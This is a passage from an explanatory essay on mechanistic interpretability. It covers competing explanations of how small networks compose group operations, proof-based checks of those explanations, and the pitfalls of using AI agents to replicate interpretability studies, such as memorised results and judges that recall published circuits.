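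Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is +1 or −1. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well. In one intervention, they changed the neurons' activation function so that negative totals counted as well as positive ones. The networks then made smaller errors, which the earlier explanation did not predict. The exchange was friendly, and the paper thanks Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling the team to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

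The third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The networks learn a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier teams reported. The new explanation also shows why networks in the first paper had learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and at least 100 for the rare one.

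To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without testing it on every question. A good explanation should make the program faster while keeping the guarantee high. They trained 100 networks, and their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Its program took about a third as long as checking every question. The explanation based on sets of shuffles guaranteed 0% for every network.

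The team that proposed the new explanation also wrote the program for the older one, so this was a developer-run test. The researchers concede that their translation may have been needlessly pessimistic, so the zeros do not refute the older explanation. They also say they understand only about half of the networks. When they inspected the ones with poor guarantees, many did not fit their explanation, so the test also exposed the limits of their own account.

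They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation based on sets could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Interventions of this kind can therefore produce results consistent with a wrong explanation. This matters beyond this dispute because interpretability researchers often rely on such interventions.

Later theory supports parts of the combined explanation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that in a simplified network each neuron settles on a single family of matrices, as the first team had observed. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies a longer version of the task. It credits Wu's team with unifying the two explanations and notes that a property of its own solution is essentially equivalent to the team's main claim.

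The three papers appeared over 20 months and dealt with networks far smaller than any that people use. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that both original papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Such findings now often end up in forum threads, social media posts or private messages, where readers of the original paper are unlikely to find them.

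### Replication by AI agents

Researchers have little reason to spend months repeating somebody else's study, so a faster substitute would be valuable. In the MechEvalAgent study, human reviewers took an average of 3.35 hours to inspect each human-written project, while the agent took about an hour and could have inspected many at once. Agents can also attempt full replications, and *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports 12 such runs on four papers. None of the four papers was about interpretability, and three were from 2016 or 2017, so the agents' underlying models had probably been trained on years of discussion of those three.

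An agent that already knows a paper's conclusion may repeat it without rediscovering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of published circuits. The agent designed its own experiments to work out what each component did. Its explanations matched those published in six earlier analyses fairly well.

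The researchers then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments to run, and it listed the components by layer and number, along with the role of each. The agent had shown few signs of this knowledge while it worked. It never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and it still got some roles wrong. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also recalled the published circuit.

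To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Its accuracy may have held steady before that because the agent filled the gaps from memory, or because it could still make out the real pattern through the noise.

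Even without memorising a paper, a model can often guess a plausible answer. Claude, for example, described an algorithm close to the published one for a task about tracking which object is in which box. Only a few circuits have detailed published explanations, and they tend to use similar kinds of components, so a good guess can come close to the published answer.

Agreement with a published paper is also a poor standard if the paper is wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers labelled one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word fragment received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks, even though its conclusion was reasonable.

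Their alternative is to swap the weights of two components and measure how much the model's output changes. If the components do the same job, the change should be small. This tests an explanation against the model instead of the literature. On most of the tasks, it tended to favour the same groupings as the human experts, though only weakly on some. It checks only whether an agent has grouped components sensibly, so the agent's description of what a group does could still be wrong.

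To make replication safer, researchers can give agents studies that appeared after their training data ends, or have them repeat an older study on a newly trained model whose results nobody has published. Hiding the report, as MechEvalAgent does, is not enough when the agent may have read it in training. Researchers can also ask the agent what it knows about the study before it runs anything, as Haklay's team did, but an agent that fails to recall a result might still be influenced by it.

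When replication takes little effort, readers may also once again not know how many attempts were made. Someone could have agents try to replicate a hundred interpretability papers overnight and publish only the five most embarrassing failures. A replication project therefore needs to list its papers before any agent starts and report the result for each one.
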